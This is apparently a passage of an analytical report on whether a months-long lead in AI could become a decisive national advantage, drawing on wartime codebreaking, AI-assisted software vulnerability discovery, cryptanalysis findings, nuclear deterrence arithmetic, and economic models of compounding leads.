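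To protect the secret, the British would not act on a decrypt until they had given the Germans another explanation. They often sent an aircraft over the target first, so that its crew would seem to have found the target. In the American naval headquarters only three people handled Ultra directly, but the Americans were bolder in using it. The head of the British tracking room sent them the warning "Too true to be good" after they sank U-boats at a remote refuelling point with only a doubtful sighting and a partial radio fix as cover.

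These precautions meant giving up some opportunities, but a lead of this kind could not have survived without them. A faster aircraft is still faster after the enemy has seen it, whereas Germany, if it had discovered the codebreaking, could have made Ultra much less useful, possibly within weeks, by introducing new settings and stricter rules for its operators.

The Germans had a similar advantage. Their naval codebreakers, the B-Dienst, read many of the Allies' orders to convoys. In February 1943 both sides were reading each other's orders about convoy ON.166. Bletchley discovered two German patrol lines, and the Allies sent the convoy south to avoid them. The B-Dienst discovered the change, and the Germans added a third line. Bletchley read that order too, but a day too late, and U-boats sank 15 ships.

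Behrens estimated from the captured diary of the U-boat command that timely B-Dienst decrypts doubled the rate at which U-boats made contact with convoys, and probably led to more than 60 additional sinkings between July 1942 and the end of May 1943. The Allies changed their convoy cipher in June 1943, and the B-Dienst never regained its earlier success. Until then, part of Bletchley's work had only offset a German lead that better Allied ciphers could have prevented.

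### Why months, and was it decisive?

Bletchley Park began reading naval Enigma regularly about nine years after Rejewski's early work, 21 months after war broke out and ten months after the first Bombe with Welchman's board. Within days, the decrypted messages were helping convoys avoid U-boats.

This was much faster than the spread of electric motors, partly because few people had to change how they worked. The navy used Ultra to decide where to send its ships but sailed and fought as before, so Ultra required little organisational change, one of the factors in Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. The codebreakers could also tell at once whether they had succeeded, whereas a factory owner in 1905 might have waited years to learn whether a new layout was profitable. The offensive of 1943 took longer because it needed new aircraft, radar and tactics.

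Britain read German U-boat messages for eight months from June 1941, which is close to a direct test of a short lead. The messages helped Britain a great deal at a time when its escorts were weak and merchant ships were scarce. But Germany had more U-boats at the end of those months than at the beginning, and it then ended Britain's advantage. A government that used AI to read a rival's messages would also risk losing its advantage.

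Hinsley claimed only that Ultra, the best-known intelligence success of the war, helped the Allies win sooner. He rejected the idea that it won the war by itself. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and the Soviet Union had withstood the first German offensives with none that he knew of. Once the United States had joined them, he thought, the Allies would have won without it.

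## Which narrow uses of AI could give a fast advantage without economy-wide adoption?

A narrow channel is a use of AI that needs few people and little reorganisation to affect the balance of power. British codebreaking against Enigma worked this way for eight months, until the U-boats changed their machines. Three tests help to identify a modern equivalent:

1. A few users are enough. One company, agency or military unit can do the work while the rest of the country carries on as before.
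2. The means of acting already exist. A plan for a new aircraft changes nothing until somebody builds the aircraft.
3. The effect comes before rivals adapt, whether by copying the method, closing the gap it exploits or striking back.

A use of AI that passes all three tests can bring a quick gain, but the gain may still be too small to decide a contest between great powers.

### Finding flaws in software

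Hackers usually break into a computer through a flaw, a mistake in its software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. A patch is a new version of the software that corrects the mistake. AI has become good at finding flaws and working out which ones an attacker could use, so patches and attacks both arrive faster.

The largest public example so far is the October 2026 security emergency over PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. It involved two flaws that had existed for more than ten years. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could see how to exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif used AI to help show that attacks were possible. Calif told the foundation that maintains PHP, and the largest web-hosting companies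 received fixes in secret over several months.

| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | First known attempts to use the flaws |
| 21 | The PHP team publishes the patches, and many organisations take their websites offline as a precaution |
| 22 | German, Dutch and Japanese officials still know of no successful break-in |
| 23–24 | Suspected Chinese hackers break into firewalls, including two that appear to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation |
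| 26 | The US government adds the flaws to its list of those that attackers are using |

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that advanced AI had found the PHP2Shell flaws before attackers did. Attackers soon followed, making their first attempts four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

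Most of the attacks failed. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, counted millions of attempts within about a day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). GreyNoise, a monitoring company, recorded 209,276 attempts in a week and confirmed only two successes, both against decoy servers it had deliberately left vulnerable (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026).

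A more careful group did much better. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributes to Chinese hackers. The hackers adapted their attack to one make of firewall and broke into 24 of the 240 they targeted, mostly two or three days after the patches came out. On 22 of the 24, they only left themselves a way back in. Dream found that they had used the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The American lead in AI did not stop them, partly because they could use an American product too.

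This channel easily passes the first two tests, since a small team can reach its targets over the internet. The third is harder to pass because AI also helps defenders. They have full access to their own code and can search it before release, and one patch protects everybody who installs it. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that AI helped defenders test the PHP fixes and researchers build working attacks. The PHP flaws also stayed mostly secret for months, long enough for the biggest hosts to prepare.

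But a patch protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers where to look for the flaw. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that in July 2026 hackers were using a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, about 90 minutes after the patch appeared. Whittaker reports that millions of websites and servers had still not installed the PHP patches at the end of October. Slow adoption limits what a country gains from AI at home, but it helps an attacker because the victims keep running old software.

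A government whose AI models find software flaws six months before its rival's do can either publish patches or keep the flaws secret. Publishing a patch protects the rival as well as its own country, because both use much of the same software. Keeping a flaw secret lets the government use it to attack, but leaves its own citizens exposed. The United States has a formal procedure for weighing this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) discusses.

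Shutting down a great power's armed forces, as Aschenbrenner imagines, would take far more than the October break-ins did. The attacker would need to get into many separate military networks, keep that access until the attack, and stop the victim from repairing the damage in time. Many of those networks are not connected to the internet. The best reason to think AI could do it anyway is that thousands of copies of a good model could work at once on adapting the attack to each target, a task that slowed down the PHP hackers.

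### Breaking ciphers

The closest modern equivalent of Bletchley's work would be AI discovering a mathematical weakness in a cipher. Governments already intercept foreign messages and store many they can't read. They could start reading these stored messages as soon as they had a method that ran on their existing computers.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography that its unreleased Claude models had found (Otto 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds, and a cipher can rely on that difficulty. Cryptographers developed such ciphers to withstand quantum computers, because a large enough one, if built, could break older systems such as RSA. The American standards agency, NIST, has two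 main lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them more efficient.

Anthropic's main result is a method by which a quantum computer could exploit that pattern. If n is the size of each structured block, the number of steps is roughly:

steps ≈ n^(c × log n)

Here c depends on how many blocks there are. If the cost rose exponentially with n, as cryptographers had expected, doubling n from 256 to 512 would double the number of digits in it. With the new method, the number of digits grows by only about 27%:

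(log 512 / log 256)² = (9/8)² ≈ 1.27

Making the blocks larger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed. (ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks.)

The attack still needs far too much computation to be practical. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had seen the results two weeks before publication, estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the work doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December, NIST (2026) issued a statement on what recent research means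 for cryptographic security.

CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new ciphers, at the highest security level each application can support, and asks NIST to standardise alternatives built on different mathematics. It was partly reassured that Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and that some of Anthropic's results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. AI can help people decide which ciphers to trust as well as help break them.

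The lattice attack fails the second test, because nobody has a quantum computer remotely large enough. A separate discovery may pass it. On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though with no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery unrelated to Anthropic's lattice work. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

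Officials have not named the affected ciphers or said whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the wording of the American guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very commonly used to protect web traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He is a cryptography engineer and his reasoning is careful, but this claim does not appear in the guidance.

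If he is right and an ordinary computer is enough, an intelligence agency could read a rival's messages until the rival changed its ciphers. Replacing them wouldn't take long for much internet traffic. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British traffic. Older government and industrial systems take years. President Trump's order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange on their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the migration.

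Changing ciphers also doesn't protect messages that the other side has already recorded. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. A country that broke a common cipher a few months before its rival replaced it might learn a great deal, such as the names of agents or the weaknesses of a weapon, from ten years of stored messages.

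In this case the AI companies told the American government about the discovery. The government then publicly urged its agencies to switch, so every rival could read the same advice. A government that wanted to exploit the discovery for as long as possible would have had to keep quiet, leaving its own systems vulnerable.

### Automating AI research

Using AI for AI research is the most important of the four channels, because better models could find more flaws, break more ciphers and design better weapons. One company can do it with its existing staff and chips. Amodei attributes AI's faster progress since the summer of 2026 mainly to its growing ability to build the next generation of models.

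How much research speeds up depends on how much of it AI can do, because the remaining steps limit the pace, as in the hospital example. If AI did half of the work instantly, research would go twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work instantly.

The true effect could be smaller, because researchers have to check the results, or larger, if AI lets them try experiments they wouldn't otherwise have time for.

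Even a confirmed doubling would not show that full automation was close, because the half of the work that is hardest for AI would still be left to automate.

### How months of lead could become more

Faster research makes a lead of a given length worth more, because the leader achieves more each month. If research doubles in speed, a six-month lead is worth a year of progress at the old pace.

The lead in months grows only if the follower is also slower. Measure progress in months of work at the old pace:

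later gap = first gap + (leader's pace − follower's pace) × time

Suppose the leader starts with a lead equal to 6 months of progress at the old pace, then works at four times that pace while the follower works at twice that pace. The follower starts 3 months behind, because it needs 3 months to cover the gap at its own speed. A year later, the gap is 6 + (4 − 2) × 12 = 30 months of old-pace progress, and the follower is 15 months behind.

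This result depends on the follower staying slower and copying nothing. Followers have copied a lot so far, which is one reason the best Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind. A leader that kept its best models to itself would make copying much harder, but it would also lose the income from selling them, which helps pay for chips.

Chips are the main limit on how fast research can go. Aschenbrenner's estimate that a million times as many researchers would speed up research only tenfold can be written as a simple rule for a fixed number of chips:

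pace = (number of researchers)^(1/6)

By this rule, doubling the pace takes 64 times as many researchers (2⁶), and quadrupling it takes 4,096 times as many (4⁶). Copying an AI researcher is cheap compared with training a human one, but every copy uses chips that could have run an experiment. And if training a new model takes two months on all of a company's chips, extra researchers can't find out any sooner whether it worked. They can choose better experiments or find ways to learn the same things from smaller ones, and optimists expect most of the gain to come from this.

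A shortage of chips holds back a follower even more. Parrack estimates that America has nine times as many chips as China. If doubling both researchers and chips doubles the pace, the same rule implies that this advantage would make American research about six times as fast, even with equal numbers of researchers. The record suggests that this is far too high, because Chinese companies could not have stayed so close behind at a sixth of the American pace. Either copying has made up most of the difference, or extra chips speed up research less than the rule assumes. The distinction matters because a leader can restrict copying but can't prevent diminishing returns.

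Better AI research also doesn't give a laboratory power by itself. A laboratory whose model is five years ahead of its rival's, measured at the earlier pace of progress, still has to apply it. It could start looking for security flaws and breakable ciphers within days, but it would need factories to build things.

### Designing weapons

A small team with a very good model might design a better missile in weeks, because choosing shapes and materials and simulating how they perform all happen on a computer. Three slower stages follow the design.

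Engineers still have to test a new design, because simulations leave things out. The F-35 fighter first flew in December 2006, and the US Marine Corps did not declare its first squadron ready for combat until July 2015. Most of those years went on testing, correcting faults, writing software and training people. AI could shorten several of these steps, and a cheap drone needs far less testing than a crewed aircraft, but testers would still have to wait for test flights, suitable weather and repairs.

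Production usually costs more than design. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, received about 4% of the Manhattan Project's money. More than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, mainly to make uranium and plutonium. If an AI had produced a perfect bomb design in 1942, it would have saved the scientists a lot of work, but the United States would still have had to build the plants. The last stage is deployment, when units learn to use the new weapon and commanders fit it into their plans. This took the US Navy years with aircraft carriers.

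New hardware therefore fails the second test, but software for weapons an army already has may pass it. If AI improves the program that guides a drone, an army can install the new version on thousands of drones in a few days, without building a factory. Such an update could matter a great deal in a war already under way. Its effect might not last, because the enemy can capture a drone, study it and change its own jammers or software, as both sides have done repeatedly in Ukraine.

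Biological weapons would need much less industry than missiles or aircraft, which is why Aschenbrenner includes them among the things the first superintelligences might provide. But they are a poor way to impose one's will on a rival, because disease can spread back to the attacker and a nuclear-armed victim could retaliate while its people were still falling ill.

### Could any of these defeat nuclear deterrence?

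A leader in AI that wants to dictate terms to another great power has to overcome that power's nuclear deterrent. Deterrence works if the attacker believes enough of the weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage. Most governments would consider the loss of even a few cities unacceptable.

To see how demanding this is, suppose a rival has 100 warheads, each on its own launcher, and that the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others. If it has a 99% chance against each, the probability of destroying them all is:

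0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

At least one warhead would survive 63% of the time. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each.

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be decisive, and that may be physically possible. But his plan requires manufacturing and positioning sensors, drones and interceptors, so it relies on the slower, industrial route to an advantage. The rival's satellites and spies would probably detect this work, and the rival could respond by building more missiles or preparing to fire them at the first warning.

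Hacking is the only one of the four channels that might disarm a rival within months, and it also undermines the calculation above. If all 100 launchers depend on the same command system, their chances of survival aren't independent. One flaw could disable all of them, and an attacker with much better AI might be the only one who knew about it.

But the attacker couldn't be sure the attack would work. It can't test it on the real system without risking discovery, and the rival may have repaired the flaw, disconnected the network from the outside or given submarine commanders a way to act without orders. If the attack failed, the attacker would probably lose several cities. A government would need extraordinary confidence in its AI to take that risk, particularly when waiting was safe. It might be more willing if it thought war was coming anyway.

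On the evidence so far, none of these uses of AI looks able to defeat a large nuclear force within a few months. This judgment is least certain for hacking, because the relevant systems are secret and AI is improving quickly. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect everything a country values. Nuclear weapons did not save the United States from defeat in Vietnam or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, because neither was willing to use them there. A country whose AI lead gave it better codebreaking, hacking and drone software might win a limited war, or force concessions in a crisis, without threatening its rival's survival.

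The table applies the three tests to each channel.

| Channel | Are a few users enough? | Do the means of acting exist? | Does the effect come before rivals adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Yes | Yes | Often, where victims are slow to install patches |
| Ciphers | Yes | Perhaps for ciphers now in use, but not for lattices | Yes for stored messages; for new ones, only until the rival switches |
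| AI research | Yes | Yes for research, but it needs another channel to become power | Only if research speeds up a lot or the follower can't keep pace |
| Weapons design | Yes for the design alone | Only for software in existing weapons | Possibly for software, but probably not for new hardware |

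## Could an early lead compound into a lasting advantage?

The productivity J-curve, usually cited as a reason for patience, also applies to latecomers. If a country needs years to train staff, redesign offices and build data centres around AI, a rival that starts later will need years too. The model by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also allows intangible capital to help produce more of itself. Managers who have reorganised one hospital, for example, should make fewer mistakes with the next. An early lead might therefore widen over decades even if it brought no quick victory.

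### What accumulates, and what leaks out

A leader accumulates experience with real customers. The roboticist Alexander Kleiner, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues quote, moved from university research to iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners. He found it much harder to build robots for millions of different homes than for the handful of places that most research papers covered. A company with many robots in use runs into the difficult problems first and can fix them before its competitors know they exist.

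A firm's methods can also be surprisingly hard to copy, as Bloom and colleagues' comparison of American-owned and other workplaces in Britain suggests. But firms do take their know-how abroad when they have a reason to, as American companies did when they took over British workplaces. Employees also take know-how with them when they change jobs, though a move between two Californian companies doesn't help China.

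An advantage in chips and factories is the hardest for rivals to copy. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) cites building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A rival can copy a model in months and still have too few chips to run it widely.

### How quickly does a head start fade?

Know-how loses value as technology changes. According to Sytsma, economists usually assume that R&D capital loses about 15% of its value a year. For buildings and equipment, Sytsma uses a rate of 7 to 12%. Skill with a particular AI model may lose value much faster, because the next model makes some of it unnecessary.

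Suppose two countries spend the same amount on know-how every year, and one starts six months earlier. If know-how loses 15% of its value a year, each country's stock after t years is proportional to 1 − 0.85ᵗ, so the leader's advantage is:

lead = (1 − 0.85^(t + 0.5)) / (1 − 0.85^t) − 1

| Value lost each year | Lead when the follower has invested for 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
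| None | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 15% | 44% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 29% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The lead shrinks even if know-how never depreciates, because six extra months of investment matter less as both stocks grow. Depreciation shrinks it faster by wiping out the leader's earliest work. The leader can keep its lead only by continuing to invest more than the follower or by getting more from each dollar. It might do this if AI raised its income and it spent the extra money on more AI.

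### A half-year lead on the same growth path

The effect of an early start on total output depends on how fast output is growing. If two economies follow the same path and one is six months ahead, the leader's advantage is simply the amount by which it grew in the past six months. For steady growth at a continuous rate g:

leader's output / follower's output = e^(g × 0.5)

At 3% annual growth, the leader is 1.5% larger, and at 30% it is 16% larger. These percentages stay the same however long the growth continues.

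The ratio rises only if growth accelerates. In the simplest version, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Output then follows:

Y = 1 / (k × (T − t))

Here k is a constant and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. The follower's date is half a year later, so:

leader's output / follower's output = 1 + 0.5 / (T − t)

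| Time before the leader's limit | Time until its output next doubles | Leader's size relative to follower |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 7 times |

Nearly all of the advantage appears in the last few months, when the formula is least believable. No economy can produce an infinite amount. Robots take time to build other robots, mines and power stations take time to expand, and technology may have limits. Once growth stops accelerating, the follower starts to close the gap. If growth settled at 30% a year, the leader's advantage would fall back to 16%. If output stopped growing, the follower would catch up six months later.

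### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson uses the accelerating path in his essay for Forethought. He argues that once a country can turn output into more AI and robot workers, its growth speeds up as its economy gets larger. The country that starts with the largest economy would then grow fastest and could end up with more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone.

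His basic argument starts from a difference in size, which can be worth far more than six months. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years become seven doublings:

2^(14/2) = 128 times as large

A six-month lead would produce the same result only if output doubled every 26 days. Davidson thinks doubling within weeks may be possible at the limits of technology, but he estimates that physical capital would at first double about once a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would make the leader about 41% larger than its rival.

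Davidson then considers several objections to his own argument, beginning with trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with each other, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks the United States might get there because Britain's share rose eightfold with industrialisation, and a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the American share to about 70%. That precedent is weak, because Britain's share started at 1% and took from 1500 to 1900 to reach 8%. The United States and its allies together are a more plausible bloc, since by his figures they already produce slightly more than half of world output.

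No country makes everything it needs, either. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third everywhere. He thinks a leading country might accept this if its economy were doubling fast enough to recover soon, or it might end trade gradually.

The objection that worries Davidson most is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might tell German engineers how to build better robots, which local companies in Germany could then take apart. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether any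 country would make that effort.

Some readers thought Davidson gave copying too much weight. They argued that people take months to dissect a new product, so if the leader were inventing things 100 times as fast as before, each product would be obsolete before anyone could copy it. They also argued that spies could learn less from employees if AI systems did the research. Davidson replied that followers would have AI to help them copy, though he accepted that six months could be a very large gap during an intelligence explosion. He added that a supplier with a near-monopoly, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with the follower. This particularly weakens the case that a short lead could be decisive, because a supplier loses little by waiting when the second-best AI is nearly ready.

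Even a successful leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and Davidson expects its rivals to catch up after that. The leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest would be very hard to challenge. But he leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

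### RAND's model of competing economies

Sytsma's RAND report gives a fuller model of when leads grow and when they fade. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening by itself, so that the follower can't restore the balance in any useful time. The term describes income, and he doesn't claim that the richer side could force the other to obey.

His model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. With slightly simplified notation, the gaps change each year as follows:

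change in quality gap = q × quality gap + β × usable deployment gap

change in deployment gap = d × deployment gap + ρ × quality gap − hardware penalty

change in hardware gap = h × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The numbers q, d and h determine how each gap would change by itself. If the number is negative, the gap shrinks through copying and catching up. Sytsma always makes d and h negative, but in some runs he makes q positive, so that a lead in quality widens by itself, as it might in an intelligence explosion. The other three numbers connect the gaps. A larger β means that developers learn more from the use of their AI, a larger ρ means that better AI spreads more widely, and a larger μ means that a richer country spends more of its advantage on hardware. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the penalty slows it down, and it learns only from the AI it can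 run.

The model also gives the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widen all three gaps. These advantages then fade, and the model's equations determine how the gaps change from there.

When hardware is plentiful, a lead erodes only if both of these conditions hold:

q + d < 0 and q × d > β × ρ

In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, use improves the AI, and better AI brings more use. If the quality and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20% a year without these links, q × d is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the lead fades. When both are 0.9, their product is 0.81, which is above 0.04, so the lead grows, even though copying is just as fast and AI isn't improving itself.

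A hardware shortage changes the loop. If investment responds quickly to profits, the lead can then grow when:

β × μ > q × (h + μ)

The leader uses its extra income to buy hardware, which lets it run more AI, and the experience improves its technology. A chip shortage limits the leader too, but it can protect the lead if the follower can't afford to expand as fast.

Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap. When hardware is plentiful, it does not change whether the lead grows.

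### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

| Head start | Lead erodes (fast investment) | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold (fast investment) | Lead reaches 100-fold (fast investment) | Lead reaches 100-fold (slow investment) |
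|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start mostly affects how soon a growing lead becomes enormous and hardly changes how often a lead erodes. The equations treat small and large gaps alike, so if a lead of two years would grow, a lead of three months would too. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

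These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for q. The values were drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs began with AI research that reinforced its own lead. When hardware is plentiful, any positive q is enough to make a lead grow. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive q. Of the other 82, 80 reached it through hardware and two through the development flywheel. About 1,500 runs should have had a negative q, and only about 5% of those ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with nearly 80% of the rest. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI research reinforces its own lead faster than rivals can copy it.

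The highest value of q comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from software progress of about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms, equivalent to doubling every six months. He assumes that automated research makes it four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for overall quality, and that a quarter of the extra progress remains as a lead after copying:

q ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

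The quarter is an assumption, and it is the number the two sides disagree on. At the other end of the range, the fastest copying in the model closes half of the quality gap in 2.3 years. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI did, so the range may exclude copying speeds that have already occurred.

Sytsma notes that the model may also exaggerate how much leads grow, because its catch-up rates stay the same however far behind the follower falls. If a larger gap gave the follower more to copy, some leads that grow without limit in the model would stop growing at a large but finite size. The model also assumes that AI can replace people in any job and that AI's owners can control it, and it leaves out allies and most trade.

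### How long would it take?

In the article *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma estimates that the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. In the fastest runs, the gap reached that size in about three years.

The early years are slow even with the highest value of q. Suppose the leader's AI starts out 28% better, a gap of 0.25, and consider only the effect of quality on itself. The gap doubles every 1.4 years, which means that the ratio squares:

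1.28 → 1.65 → 2.7 → 7.4 → 55

The last of these steps comes after about five and a half years. In the first year, the leader's advantage grows from 28% to about 50%.

This also explains why the follower does better to respond early. It would have to improve its AI by about an extra 13% a year to stop a 28% gap from widening, and by about an extra 120% a year if the gap were fivefold. Once the gap reached 100-fold, a leader spending 10% of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire annual output on it each year.

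Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's hardware and slows its research. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. A milder policy, which limited where the leader could sell and use its AI, prevented that gap in 19% and 1% of the runs, respectively. When the follower acted before the gap was large, strong denial worked in about a quarter of the runs with an intelligence explosion. These figures may be optimistic, because a country with a fifth of its rival's income may have little power to cut off the rival's supplies.

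### Lasting advantage and quick advantage

A lasting advantage depends far more on a lasting difference in growth than on who starts first. If the leader grew 3% a year, a follower six months behind would overtake it in about 18 months by growing one percentage point faster. If the leader instead grew a point faster, its economy after 30 years would be about 35% larger than it would otherwise have been. That difference in growth would have to come from something rivals can't easily copy, such as abundant chips, cheap energy or better management. American industry kept much of its pre-electrification lead over Britain for decades but lost the extra lead it gained while electrifying.

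A few months could still matter if the two economies were otherwise nearly equal and leads compounded, because a small early difference might then determine which country became dominant. That country might not win quickly, though. In all but the fastest RAND runs, the follower would have more than three years to copy, invest more, find allies or threaten war before the gap reached 100-fold.

A country with a much larger economy can't always impose its will on others. One reader of Davidson's essay noted that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet both can deter the United States with nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country with such a large economic advantage would eventually have the technology to overcome that deterrent. His reply is about the long run, so it gives little support to the idea that a lead of a few months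 could overcome it.

### A second Great Divergence?

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will cause a second one. The Council advises a president who has declared that America will win the AI race, but its paper doesn't forecast a divergence or model how one would happen. It also sets aside AI that can do everything people can, the case that Davidson and Sytsma study.

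Most of its evidence concerns who is ahead now:

| Measure | American position |
|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion, against $9 billion in China |
| AI computing capacity, May 2025 | About 74% of the world total |
| Quality of the best models | 11 months ahead of Israel, the last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200 |
| Use of ChatGPT | 19% of the world's traffic |

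The first two rows somewhat overstate the American lead. Chinese public spending on AI was an estimated $56 billion in 2025, and the computing figure comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20% of the world's large AI computing clusters. Still, the lead is largest in things that take money and years to build, and much smaller in models, which rivals can copy. This pattern is closer to the hardware route in Sytsma's model than to a decisive lead in software.

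The Council of Economic Advisers expects productivity gains to lag behind adoption, as they did with computers. The estimates it collects of AI's effect on the level of GDP range from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. In one study, Alonso and colleagues estimate a long-run gain of 4.7 to 19.5% for the United States. Their highest figure applies if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, in which case richer countries pull away from poorer ones.

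In the more likely kind of second Great Divergence, the United States and China may both pull ahead while the poorest countries fall much further behind. Middle-income countries accounted for about half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity.
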